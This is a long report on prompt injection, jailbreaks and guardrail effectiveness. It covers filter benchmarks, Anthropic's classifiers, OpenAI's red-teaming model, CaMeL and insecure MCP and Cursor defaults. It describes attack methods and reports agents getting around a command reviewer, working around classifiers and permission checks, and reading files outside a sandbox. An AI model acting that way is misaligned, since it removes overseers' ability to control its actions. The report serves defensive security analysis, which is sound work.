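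In a test by Waibl and colleagues, Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests. The harmless requests were disguised in the same kinds of ways as the jailbreaks, and any alert on them counted as a mistake, so the 81.9% can't be taken as the rate for ordinary customers. A vendor could fairly reply that honest customers rarely disguise a question. Lakera's own false-alarm rate of less than 0.5% refers to customers' normal traffic after adjustment, so both figures can be right.

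Waibl and colleagues found that general-purpose models used as judges handled disguised requests better than specialised filters did. The models wrongly flagged a median of 14.2% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 50.4% for the filters, but the typical judge took 37 times as long. On undisguised harmful content, specialised filters matched the best general-purpose models and ran about five times faster. The comparison did not include agents or attackers who adapt.

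In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested commercial guardrails on an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems. Such an agent reads logs, which often contain text typed by strangers. Shah, an Amazon employee who did the study independently, planted 32 harmful commands in realistic logs and similar records. Microsoft's filter flagged one and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's guardrail didn't inspect tool results. The filters flagged the same commands when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log, which again suggests that the form of the text matters as much as its content.

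In Shah's experiment, the model and its instructions mattered far more than the filters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86% of trials. When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, the rate fell to 30% for Llama and below 2% for the other seven models. The company that builds the agent can choose both the model and the instructions for all its users. Telling the agent only to report means giving up automatic repairs, but a builder could still allow repairs by having a person approve each one.

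Google told Shah that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope" for its bug bounty programme. Outside researchers therefore have less reason to look for gaps in Model Armor, which makes it harder for public exposure to improve the filter.

Free filters have gaps too. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, found that the guardrails showed some promise in detecting injections but had critical gaps in checking agents' tool calls. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard's detector on attacks and harmless prompts with similar wording. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the harmless prompts, the detector caught only 0.3% of the attacks.

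### Filters in daily use

Evidence from live systems comes mainly from the companies that run them. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber built for its own customer-facing agents. The filter blocks requests and replies that don't fit a description of what each agent is for. Uber uses an AI model to write the description from the agent's code and product plans. It then runs the filter on real traffic without blocking anything, and adds to the description any legitimate requests that had been left out.

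On a set of test messages, a judge with only a general description of the agent approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. Giving the judge a list of permitted purposes, which the team revised once after studying the errors, cut this to 4.7%. The judge blocked about 3.7% of legitimate messages in both cases. With only a list of forbidden purposes, it approved 49.0% of the messages it should have blocked, mostly because it let through harmless requests meant for other agents.

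Uber wanted guardrail decisions in under a tenth of a second, which models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't consistently deliver over the network. The model it chose approved at least 99% of harmless queries in trials but let through 15% of hostile ones. A more accurate model let through 7%, but Uber judged it too slow. Pal and colleagues report very low rates of both kinds of error in production.

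Uber's filter doesn't cover instructions hidden in documents or tool results, so it would probably miss the forged linen invoice. It also depends on knowledge Uber already had, so an outside vendor could copy the method only if the customer shared the agent's code and traffic or wrote the list of purposes itself.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells. Once staff confirm that a new type of jailbreak or harmful content has got through, AI agents write training examples, check them and retrain the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

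These are a vendor's figures for its own product. Sangfor judges each update on test sets it built for that threat, so success means only that the filter passed those tests, whether or not attackers gave up. The system also needs about 30 examples of a new threat before it can start, so some customers may meet an attack before the update arrives, as with virus signatures. Still, an update within a day is a real advantage over retraining a large model, and it reaches every Sangfor customer, though not people who use the same AI models without Sangfor's filter.

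### Why no set of rules can be complete

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that even frequent updates could never close every gap in a filter. Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards agency, and later published the proof in the journal IEEE Security & Privacy, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

The proof treats a guardrail as a computer program that can confirm a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof of that statement. It also assumes there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. This is reasonable if prompts have no maximum length, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.

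The main step adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the shortest program that can print a given text. A tiny program can print the letter A a million times, but some texts have no program much shorter than themselves. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, and each prints at most one text, so infinitely many forbidden prompts can be printed only by longer programs.

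If the guardrail could prove that a particular forbidden prompt can only be printed by a program more than a million bits long, someone could write a program that searches through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt that has a valid proof. This program needs 20 bits to store the number one million, plus some fixed instructions. If the instructions take 10,000 bits, a program of only 10,020 bits prints a prompt that was proved to need more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the guardrail can't prove the statement about any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

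Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But the statement that the guardrail can't prove is about the length of programs, and the published argument doesn't connect that to whether a prompt is forbidden. The argument also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts one by one, which is close to assuming a way to recognise them. And any such limit can apply only to guardrails that let useful requests through, because a guardrail that blocked everything would withstand every prompt. The conclusion is still plausible, given how many ways there are to phrase a request and Cohen's similar result about viruses.

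Another version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite. A table could in principle list the right answer for each, but nobody could build it because there are far too many prompts to check.

Even if the argument had no gaps, the theorem would show only that a successful prompt exists. It would apply equally to a filter that misses one attack in a billion and one that misses half of them. It also gives no method for finding such a prompt, so it can't show how much work an attack would take. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks and adding them to the rules. The aim, as quoted in Help Net Security, is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

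### Overconfidence and the vendors' reply

Schulhoff takes a much harsher view in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. Schulhoff, who helped run the competition in *The Attacker Moves Second*, writes that guardrails "likely make you overconfident in your security posture". The essay also describes a typical sale, though Schulhoff admits the account is somewhat speculative. A vendor runs an automated attack tool on a company's AI system and gets it to produce something alarming. The head of security asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost everything.

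Such a demonstration is poor evidence because it would work on any current model. It doesn't show whether the company has anything to lose or whether the guardrail works. According to Schulhoff, a chatbot with no access to private data or tools can do little harm that its users couldn't do elsewhere, while an agent that reads strangers' email and sends replies is in real danger. To test the guardrail, a buyer could ask the vendor to use the same attack tool on it. Schulhoff expects the guardrail to break.

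Schulhoff also has something to sell, including courses on AI security and private tests of companies' systems. A company that believes the essay may spend its guardrail budget on those instead. But Schulhoff concedes in the essay that monitoring, compliance and governance products are useful, and that narrow guardrails, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors, may be useful too.

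Vendors can accept most of the test results and still defend their products by arguing that a guardrail is one layer among several, that it makes attacks take more effort, and that it alerts the customer to attempts. Unit 42 argues for layers, describing guardrails as an additional checkpoint for cases that a model's training misses, and one that a company can update without changing the model.

How much another layer helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. The earlier figure of a 1% chance per attempt is right only if the model obeys a tenth of the instructions that the filter misses. If the filter misses exactly the instructions that the model obeys, 10% get through and the filter adds no protection. An adaptive attacker looks for text that defeats both, and Nasr and colleagues found that even several filters together didn't stop their attacks. The layers are more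 likely to fail on different attacks when the attacker sends the same message to thousands of targets.

The data also partly support the claim about attackers' effort. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries rose from 13 without a filter to between 21 and 46 with one. A few dozen extra tries add little work for an automated search. Schulhoff also says that guardrails didn't discourage people in live contests, even when an attack took longer. But contestants had prizes to win and risked nothing by failing. A criminal with many other targets may move on to one of them, which none of these tests measured.

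Detection and logging are the vendors' strongest argument, because the tests mostly left them out. In the AgentDojo experiment, nobody responded to failed attempts. Half of the successful searches needed at least 13 tries even without a filter, so a service that locked out attackers after ten failures would have stopped more than half of them. The service would have to notice the failures, and a filter's alerts can help with that. A lockout is less useful against an attacker who practises on a private copy.

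The overconfidence that Schulhoff describes would be a case of risk compensation, and no test has measured it. To measure it, researchers would have to compare what companies let their agents do before and after they buy a guardrail. Vendors may already have some of this evidence, since a product that checks tool calls could record whether a customer's agents begin to make larger payments or send more email after the customer turns on blocking.

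## What AI platform makers can build in

David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had dealt with the danger. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. He fears a similar wave if companies put language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection. This time there may be no equally good remedy.

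A language model reads instructions and data as one run of text, so it has no counterpart to the parameterised query. A developer can train the model to give the system's instructions priority, or put marks around an email to show that it is data. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but an attack can still succeed because the marks are also text and training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the right instructions.

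David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection with an older problem, the confused deputy, which is a program that has some authority and can be tricked into using it for somebody who has none. The hotel's payment agent fits this description because it can move the hotel's money and a criminal can't. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whose authority it is acting on. A language model can't keep track of that reliably, so David C calls it "inherently confusable".

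Designers should plan for an attacker who controls every tool the agent can use. If a company couldn't tolerate that, the job may not suit a language model. David C writes that no "product or appliance" can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, and warns buyers about any that claims to "stop" it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

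Microsoft had a working firewall in Windows XP and a working block on Office macros, and it left both off for years. Critics can't fairly accuse AI companies of the same thing, because none has a complete fix for prompt injection. But a platform maker can make attacks fail more often and limit the damage when they succeed, and it decides how much of this protection to switch on. If guardrail sales delay anything, they delay these partial measures.

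### Training models to ignore planted instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that automatically searches for weaknesses, because human testers can't keep up with new releases. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for successful attacks, then trains its other models to resist them while still finishing the user's task.

In August 2026, GPT-Red succeeded in 3.77% of its attempts to attack GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other outside material, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.21% for the next flagship model, which is 94% lower.

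Astra was trained against GPT-Red's methods, so a test with GPT-Red's attacks overstates how well it resists attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, provides an outside check, using attacks from public competitions that work on many different models. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was still large on this test. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the chance of at least one success fell by about two thirds, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

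Not everyone gets the most resistant model, so training raises the baseline only as far as the model that free users get. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports that from October 2026 ChatGPT's paid plans used GPT-6 Sol and its free plan used the smaller GPT-6 Luna. In OpenAI's tests with hidden instructions, Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks and Luna 95.80%. Luna's 4.20% failure rate was about 20 times Astra's. It was also slightly higher than the 2.94% that TechRepublic gives for Luna's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, though the two figures may not be comparable if OpenAI changed the test in between.

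Anthropic's models do better on Gray Swan's benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. The figure for the best rival in Anthropic's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

But the benchmark is a fixed list, and such lists become outdated. The Decoder reported a 15-attempt figure of 2.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In the September card, the same model scored 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The figure probably rose because the new attacks were harder for Opus 5, not because the model had become weaker.

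Anthropic also publishes results against stronger attackers. For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on the test scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. For the browser test, people wrote attacks that worked on an older Claude model, and each scenario allowed 10 attempts. These are the results for Fable 5.1, with and without Anthropic's added safeguards:

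| Setting | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

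The same model can therefore look nearly immune or badly exposed, depending on the attacker and the task. Anthropic calls the stronger coding attacker a stress test because it practised on the test scenarios and could fail without consequences. A real criminal usually can't see the target's setup. The zero for browsing may understate the risk, because nobody adapted those attacks to Fable 5.1, and a system that fails in two or three scenarios out of a hundred could pass all 110 by luck.

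Attacks have nevertheless become less successful in some settings. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 an attacker with 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of getting through to Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen, and a 57.1% chance with safeguards on. Seven months later, the figure for Fable 5.1 was 14% (2 of 14 scenarios), although the attacker and scenarios may have changed too.

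People still get past built-in safeguards. In a November 2026 competition listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, about 4,500 participants made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. Gray Swan uses its competitions to collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so these figures don't measure injection alone.

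### Classifiers that the model's maker runs

AI companies also put filters around their own models. The best documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which target jailbreaks rather than prompt injection and try to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The victims of such a weapon would be strangers to the business that deploys the model, so that business has little reason to pay for the protection itself. This is the externality problem again, and it makes the model's maker the natural supplier.

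The "constitution" is a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic has a language model write thousands of example conversations about both allowed and forbidden topics, translates them, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

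Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the design with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a public challenge that February, four people got past all eight levels. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question.

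The first version judged each answer on its own, so an attacker could break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces or have the model answer in code words. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This takes a lot of computation, so a lighter check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to that classifier.

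The lightweight check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers as it runs. The model already computes those numbers, so reading them takes almost no extra computing. An outside vendor can't read them when the model runs on somebody else's servers. The combined system costs one-fortieth as much as using the full classifier on everything, and adds about 1% to running costs. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, and about 1,700 hours of attacks revealed one serious weakness.

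At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse about 500, compared with about 10,000 for a filter with a 1% false positive rate. The comparison favors Anthropic, because few ordinary requests resemble a question about nerve gas. Cybersecurity is harder, since defenders and criminals ask many of the same questions. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless work while it tries to make them more accurate.

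These classifiers also determine who can use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with legitimate work in biology or security can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to make the classifiers work, because without them it could sell its best model to far fewer people. It also has a reason to play down failures. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 just after its launch, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

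### When one safeguard weakens another

Anthropic has a separate set of probes for prompt injection. They inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, much as an outside guardrail does. In the stronger coding test, they cut the success rate of single attempts by 77%, from 56.87% to 12.80%. They made hardly any difference against repeated attempts. Given 200 tries at each scenario, Shade still broke 36 of the 40, compared with 38 without the probes.

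In the same test, a safeguard against dangerous users inadvertently sent honest users' requests to a model that obeyed strangers more easily. *Behold Mythos!* explains that when Fable's classifiers flag a request as risky, they can refuse it or hand it to an older model, which for cybersecurity is Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the stronger coding test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

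Those numbers probably overstate the gap between the two models. Injected text that looked like hacking may itself have triggered the classifier, so Opus 4.8 could have received the worst attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attacks were weaker, the hand-over made no measurable difference. Anthropic says it is working on the interaction between its classifiers.

Anthropic designed both safeguards and could see the conflict in its own data. A customer who adds an outside filter has a harder time noticing such a conflict. If the filter rewrites a suspicious email, for example, the new wording might trigger the AI maker's classifier or get past it, and neither the filter's vendor nor the AI maker would see the whole sequence.

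### Limits on what an agent can do

Training and classifiers reduce the chance that an attack works, while limits on what the agent can do reduce the harm from attacks that succeed. An ordinary program can enforce these limits without judging any text. David C wants designers to rely more on such limits than on keeping hostile text away from the model.

The oldest such limit is least privilege, giving a program only the powers its job requires. An agent that summarises the hotel's mail needs to read messages but not send them. Without a tool for sending, it can't forward the guest list even if a hidden instruction tells it to. A sandbox applies the same principle to files and networks. A coding agent sealed off from the internet can't send a password file anywhere, even if something it reads tells it to. Schulhoff, a critic of guardrails, considers an agent that writes and runs code safe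 if it works in a sandbox with no access to outside data.

Agents often need the permissions that such restrictions remove to do useful work. Most coding agents have to download software, and an office assistant that can't send mail is much less useful. David C recommends reducing an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, but The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the rule's proposer admits it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Sandboxes also have flaws. One of Anthropic's outside testers saw Claude Mythos 5.1 use one to read files outside the sandbox, an incident that Anthropic rated as low severity.

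A maker can leave an agent a power but require a person's approval before the agent uses it. OpenAI tested this in simulated offices where instructions were ambiguous and permissions confusing, but every task could be finished safely. Without a confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm, such as a leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases. With the policy, which is OpenAI's default, it did so in 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because training had already removed most of the mistakes. Its data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

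OpenAI supplies this policy as written instructions, so it works only if the model follows them, and an attacker who takes over the model may cause it to ignore them. Approval is more reliable when the program around the model withholds the payment until a person clicks a button to approve it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses an approach between these two, in which a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

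Such a reviewer also has to withstand the agent's own attempts to get around it. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of OpenAI's trials, usually by sending a similar command again. In 0.3% of trials it exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup. Astra did neither. In fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers or broken permission checks to finish what the user had asked for. None of these cases involved an attacker. An outside guardrail on an agent's tool calls would have to cope with the same behavior.

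### CaMeL, step by step

Least privilege fails when a task needs both private data and the ability to send it. In Schulhoff's example, a user asks an assistant to read the day's emails and forward any about operations to the user's chief of staff. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward mail to an attacker. The assistant couldn't do the task without permission to both read and send email, so neither permission can be removed.

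*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL for such cases. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that can take actions and one that reads untrusted text. The team, mainly from Google and ETH Zurich, included Kern, whose database interfaces at Google accept no commands built from a visitor's text. CaMeL applies much the same principle to an agent.

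It starts by showing the user's request, and nothing else, to a planning model. This model never sees an email. It writes a short program for the task, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
for email in get_emails(today):
    if ask_reader("Is this about operations?", email):
        forward(email, to=directory["chief of staff"])
```

An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, then runs the program line by line. When it fetches the emails, it labels each one with where it came from and who may read it. Any value computed from an email inherits those labels.

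At the second line, the interpreter passes each email to a reading model, which has no tools and here can answer only yes or no. The hidden instruction may well fool the model, but the worst result is a wrong answer. The chief of staff might then receive an irrelevant email or miss an important one.

The interpreter checks the call against a security policy before it forwards anything. A policy might allow the message if the recipient's address came from the user or the staff directory. Here it did, so the interpreter sends the email. Nothing goes to the attacker, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened an email, and no line of the program sends mail to an address found in one.

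The labels matter more in a task such as "send Bob the document he asked for", where the program has to take the document's name, and perhaps Bob's address, from his message. An attacker who can change that message could substitute a different file or recipient without changing the program. The labels would show that the address came from an email and that the recipient has no right to read the file. The interpreter could then refuse to send it, or ask the user.

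The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues later used to attack filters. The first version of the paper reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force. A revised version reported 77%, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent with no defence. These percentages measure useful work, not attacks stopped. The guarantee applies to every attack that needs a forbidden action, however the attacker words it.

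CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points is small compared with the loss from the best filter in Nasr and colleagues' test, which cut completed tasks by nearly half and still let most adaptive attacks through. The two experiments used different models, so only the rough sizes of the losses are comparable. CaMeL is also more expensive to run, since it needed nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

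### Where CaMeL stops

CaMeL can't handle a task whose steps depend on what an email says. If a manager tells the assistant to "do whatever the client asks in this message", the planning model can't write the program without reading the message. Much office work is like that. A developer could let the planner read the client's email, but the client would then control the agent.

Text can also do harm without any forbidden action. If a user asks for a summary of an email, an attacker can make the reading model write a false one, and CaMeL will deliver it. Information may leak indirectly too. If a program contacts an outside website once for each unpaid bill, the site's owner can learn the number of bills by counting the visits, even though the program never sends the bills.

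The greatest practical difficulty is writing the policies. If the hotel's clerk asks a CaMeL agent to pay the forged linen invoice, CaMeL records that the account number came from an email, but it blocks the payment only if somebody has written a policy that limits payments to approved accounts. A policy that is too strict will interrupt staff so often that they approve everything.

Schulhoff originally made a different criticism, that CaMeL breaks down when a task requires both reading and sending mail. In a note added on February 10, 2026, Schulhoff withdrew it, calling the description a "mischaracterization" and accepting that the attack doesn't work against CaMeL. Schulhoff also objected in the same passage that most engineering teams lack the time or talent to build something so complex. That objection doesn't depend on the mistake, and it is a reason for the makers of agent frameworks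 to build the interpreter once for everybody.

Simpler designs are enough for some tasks. A later paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025), describes an agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A hotel could use one to let guests book a table or request towels. Because the agent doesn't see results, nothing a stranger writes elsewhere can reach it, but it also can't answer questions about what it has just done.

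### What the maker can do, and what only the customer knows

Only the company that trains a model can change how the model responds to a planted instruction, and only a company that runs the model can read its internal activations while it runs. The maker of the agent framework decides which tools an agent starts with, whether the sandbox is on, and whether a payment waits for approval. It can set these defaults once for every customer, including those who never open the settings.

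But only the hotel knows which accounts belong to its suppliers, which guests have asked for privacy, and whether its clerks need to act on strangers' mail, so neither company can build that information into its defaults. For example, a payment of 40,000 may be routine in the week the hotel replaces its mattresses but alarming at any other time.

A platform maker can still choose a safe default, such as a payment tool that refuses every transfer until the customer supplies a list of approved accounts. Customers would then have to do some work before their agents could make payments, and some would choose a rival that worked at once. The same commercial pressure kept the Windows XP firewall off by default, and nothing about language models makes it easier to resist.

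Makers are also taking over some of the monitoring that guardrail vendors offer. OpenAI now monitors all tool use by Astra outside the company for signs that the model is misbehaving, which it says takes significant computing power. This monitoring covers customers who have bought nothing extra. But OpenAI can't learn from it that the linen supplier has never banked in that country before, so the hotel still needs a record of its own agent's actions and somebody who reads it.

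### Where an outside filter still adds something

An outside filter is most useful where the maker's own protections don't apply. Anyone can run an open model such as Llama on their own machines, without any classifiers the maker runs on its own servers. A commercial model's protections may come only with particular products. Anthropic describes its injection probes as part of "many of our products", and they were off when Gray Swan ran its benchmark. A hotel that builds its own agent on Claude can't assume it gets the same protection as a user of Anthropic's browser agent.

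Customers of Fable 5.1 sometimes get an answer from Opus 4.8, and a filter of their own checks both models' answers in the same way. With such a filter, a company that uses models from three makers can apply one set of rules to all of them and keep one log. The filter can also look for malicious links or card numbers in a summary that a CaMeL-style design would pass on, because such designs don't check what a text says.

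The gain from an outside product is smaller where the maker already runs a filter. If the product caught half of the attacks that Anthropic's probes miss in the stronger coding test, successful attempts would fall from 12.8% to 6.4%. That reduction is well worth having against a criminal who sends one message to each of a thousand companies. If the product caught only what the probes already catch, the figure would stay at 12.8%. Vendors rarely publish results with the maker's protections switched on, so buyers can't tell which case applies to them.

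Outside companies have had a wider effect by attacking models than by providing filters. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their scores on Gray Swan's benchmark, so competitors and customers can see a poor result, and any improvement in the model reaches people who have never heard of Gray Swan. Gray Swan works in partnership with the companies it grades, a weakness Anderson found in older security evaluations. But it also publishes its own results for 78 models, and makers can't choose which of those scores to show.

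## Insecure defaults in AI agent products, and who fixed them

Prompt injection has no complete fix, so slow progress against it is weak evidence of neglect. AI agent products also have ordinary insecure defaults, such as servers that don't require a login, and programmers have known how to fix most of these for decades. These defaults are a fairer test of whether third-party security products delay fixes or lead to them.

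### MCP and the optional login

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Without a standard, a developer who wants an agent to use a booking system, a calendar and a bank has to write a separate connection to each. With MCP, the company behind the booking system runs an MCP server, a program that lists the tools it offers. The AI application contains an MCP client, which fetches the list, shows it to the model and sends the model's tool calls to the server. The same server works with any application that supports MCP.

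Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, while others are remote and take requests over the web. Anyone who finds the address of a remote server with no login can use its tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version of MCP grew out of local use and didn't require remote servers to have a login. The protocol's major changes in March 2025, less than five months after its launch, included a "comprehensive authorization framework" (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

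Under that framework, the server refuses the client's first request and tells it where the user can log in. The client opens the login page in the user's browser. Once the user agrees, the client receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request. The server has to check that the login service issued the token specifically for this server.

These rules are strict, but they apply only to servers that choose to have this kind of login. The July version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still describes authorization as "OPTIONAL". There are decent reasons for that. A program on the user's own machine doesn't need a web login, and neither does a public bus timetable. Logins also take up most of developers' integration time, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). But MCP's official software kits could still refuse to start a remote server without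 a login unless the developer explicitly chose to run it that way.

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers they examined by hand were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which gave anyone access to more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The people in those records could not have protected themselves by changing a setting or buying a product.

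*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports authentication problems in 380 of 414 servers (92%) tested in July 2026. These problems seem to include more than missing logins, so the figure doesn't contradict the 40.55%. Of 464 servers in one count, 193 had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many are short-lived experiments. Both percentages therefore probably overstate how many working businesses are exposed.

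Requiring a login would not be enough by itself. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used the standard login and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common flaw, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved a feature that lets any application register itself with the login service automatically. MCP's maintainers had already made this feature a fallback in November 2025, and in July 2026 they announced that they would eventually remove it. They also began to require clients to check which login service had answered before completing a login. They cite a year of discussions with developers and mention no public incident, so public pressure may have had little to do with these changes. The changes protect only the users of servers that have a login.

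The July revision also makes add-on security products easier to build. Clients must now put the requested tool's name in a header, where an outside gateway or web application firewall can read it without parsing the whole message. Vendors were already using the gap to argue for outside controls. For example, Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) cites the 40.55% figure in support of adding one.

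### Programs that start without a check

Local MCP servers have a different weakness. When an AI application starts one, the official MCP development kits run whatever command the application gives them. Tom's Hardware reports that user text can reach that command unchecked, and that the affected software has more than 150 million downloads. Researchers at OX Security, which sells software security tools, filed over 30 reports about the problem in various products between November 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

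Anthropic has a reasonable point, because the software's purpose is to start programs, and only the application's developer knows which ones are legitimate. But Kern's argument about Google's database interfaces counts against it. If an interface accepts any command, every developer has to add the same check, and somebody will eventually forget.

By then Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation, so the decision no longer rested with one company. The maintainers' announcement of the July revision doesn't mention a change to how local programs start. Dumbris (2026) was promoting an outside remedy by April 20, describing it in *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior.'* as a "Security Layer That Fixes It Anyway".

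### Thirteen days and eight months at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Users approved an MCP server's settings once, and anyone with access to a shared project could then change those settings without triggering a new approval request. Check Point privately reported this flaw to Cursor's maker in July 2025, and the company fixed it in 13 days. BeyondMachines reports that version 1.3, released on July 29, asks for approval again after every change, even an added space. Check Point published the flaw in August, so the company acted without public pressure, though it could expect Check Point to publish eventually.

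According to Rapid7, Cursor also began requiring authentication on March 31, 2026, for a connection to its cloud agent that hostile web pages could previously use. No public dispute seems to have preceded the fix, and users of a cloud service don't have to install anything to benefit.

Another flaw took much longer to address. On December 15, 2025, Mindgard, which tests AI systems and sells protection for them, reported that Cursor on Windows could run a program planted in a project folder as soon as the user opened the folder. Programmers call this kind of flaw an untrusted search path. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Cursor's head of security acknowledged that an automation failure had kept the report out of the usual process. Mindgard sent it again through HackerOne, which handles such reports for many companies.

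HackerOne at first closed the report as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard says its later requests for updates went unanswered, and it published the flaw on July 14, 2026.

In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor defended the decision by citing a "shared responsibility model". Under this model, customers decide which projects to open. The attack worked only on Windows and only if the malicious file was already in the folder. Customers who handle risky projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor accepted blame only for failing to keep Mindgard informed.

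Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* answers that Workspace Trust is off by default and restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day and expect to read the code without running it. The makers of several tools for Git, which most programmers use to track changes, had already fixed the same kind of flaw by having their tools look for programs only in trusted places.

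Cursor later made much the same change. In August it added a note to its statement telling users to install version 3.13.25 or later. A customer's forum post, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, mentions press reports in which Cursor said it had "addressed" the problem on July 13, the day before Mindgard published. The customer wanted an official notice because most companies won't accept press coverage as proof of a fix in their security reviews. Cursor replied that it had changed the behaviour itself, as well as offering Workspace Trust.

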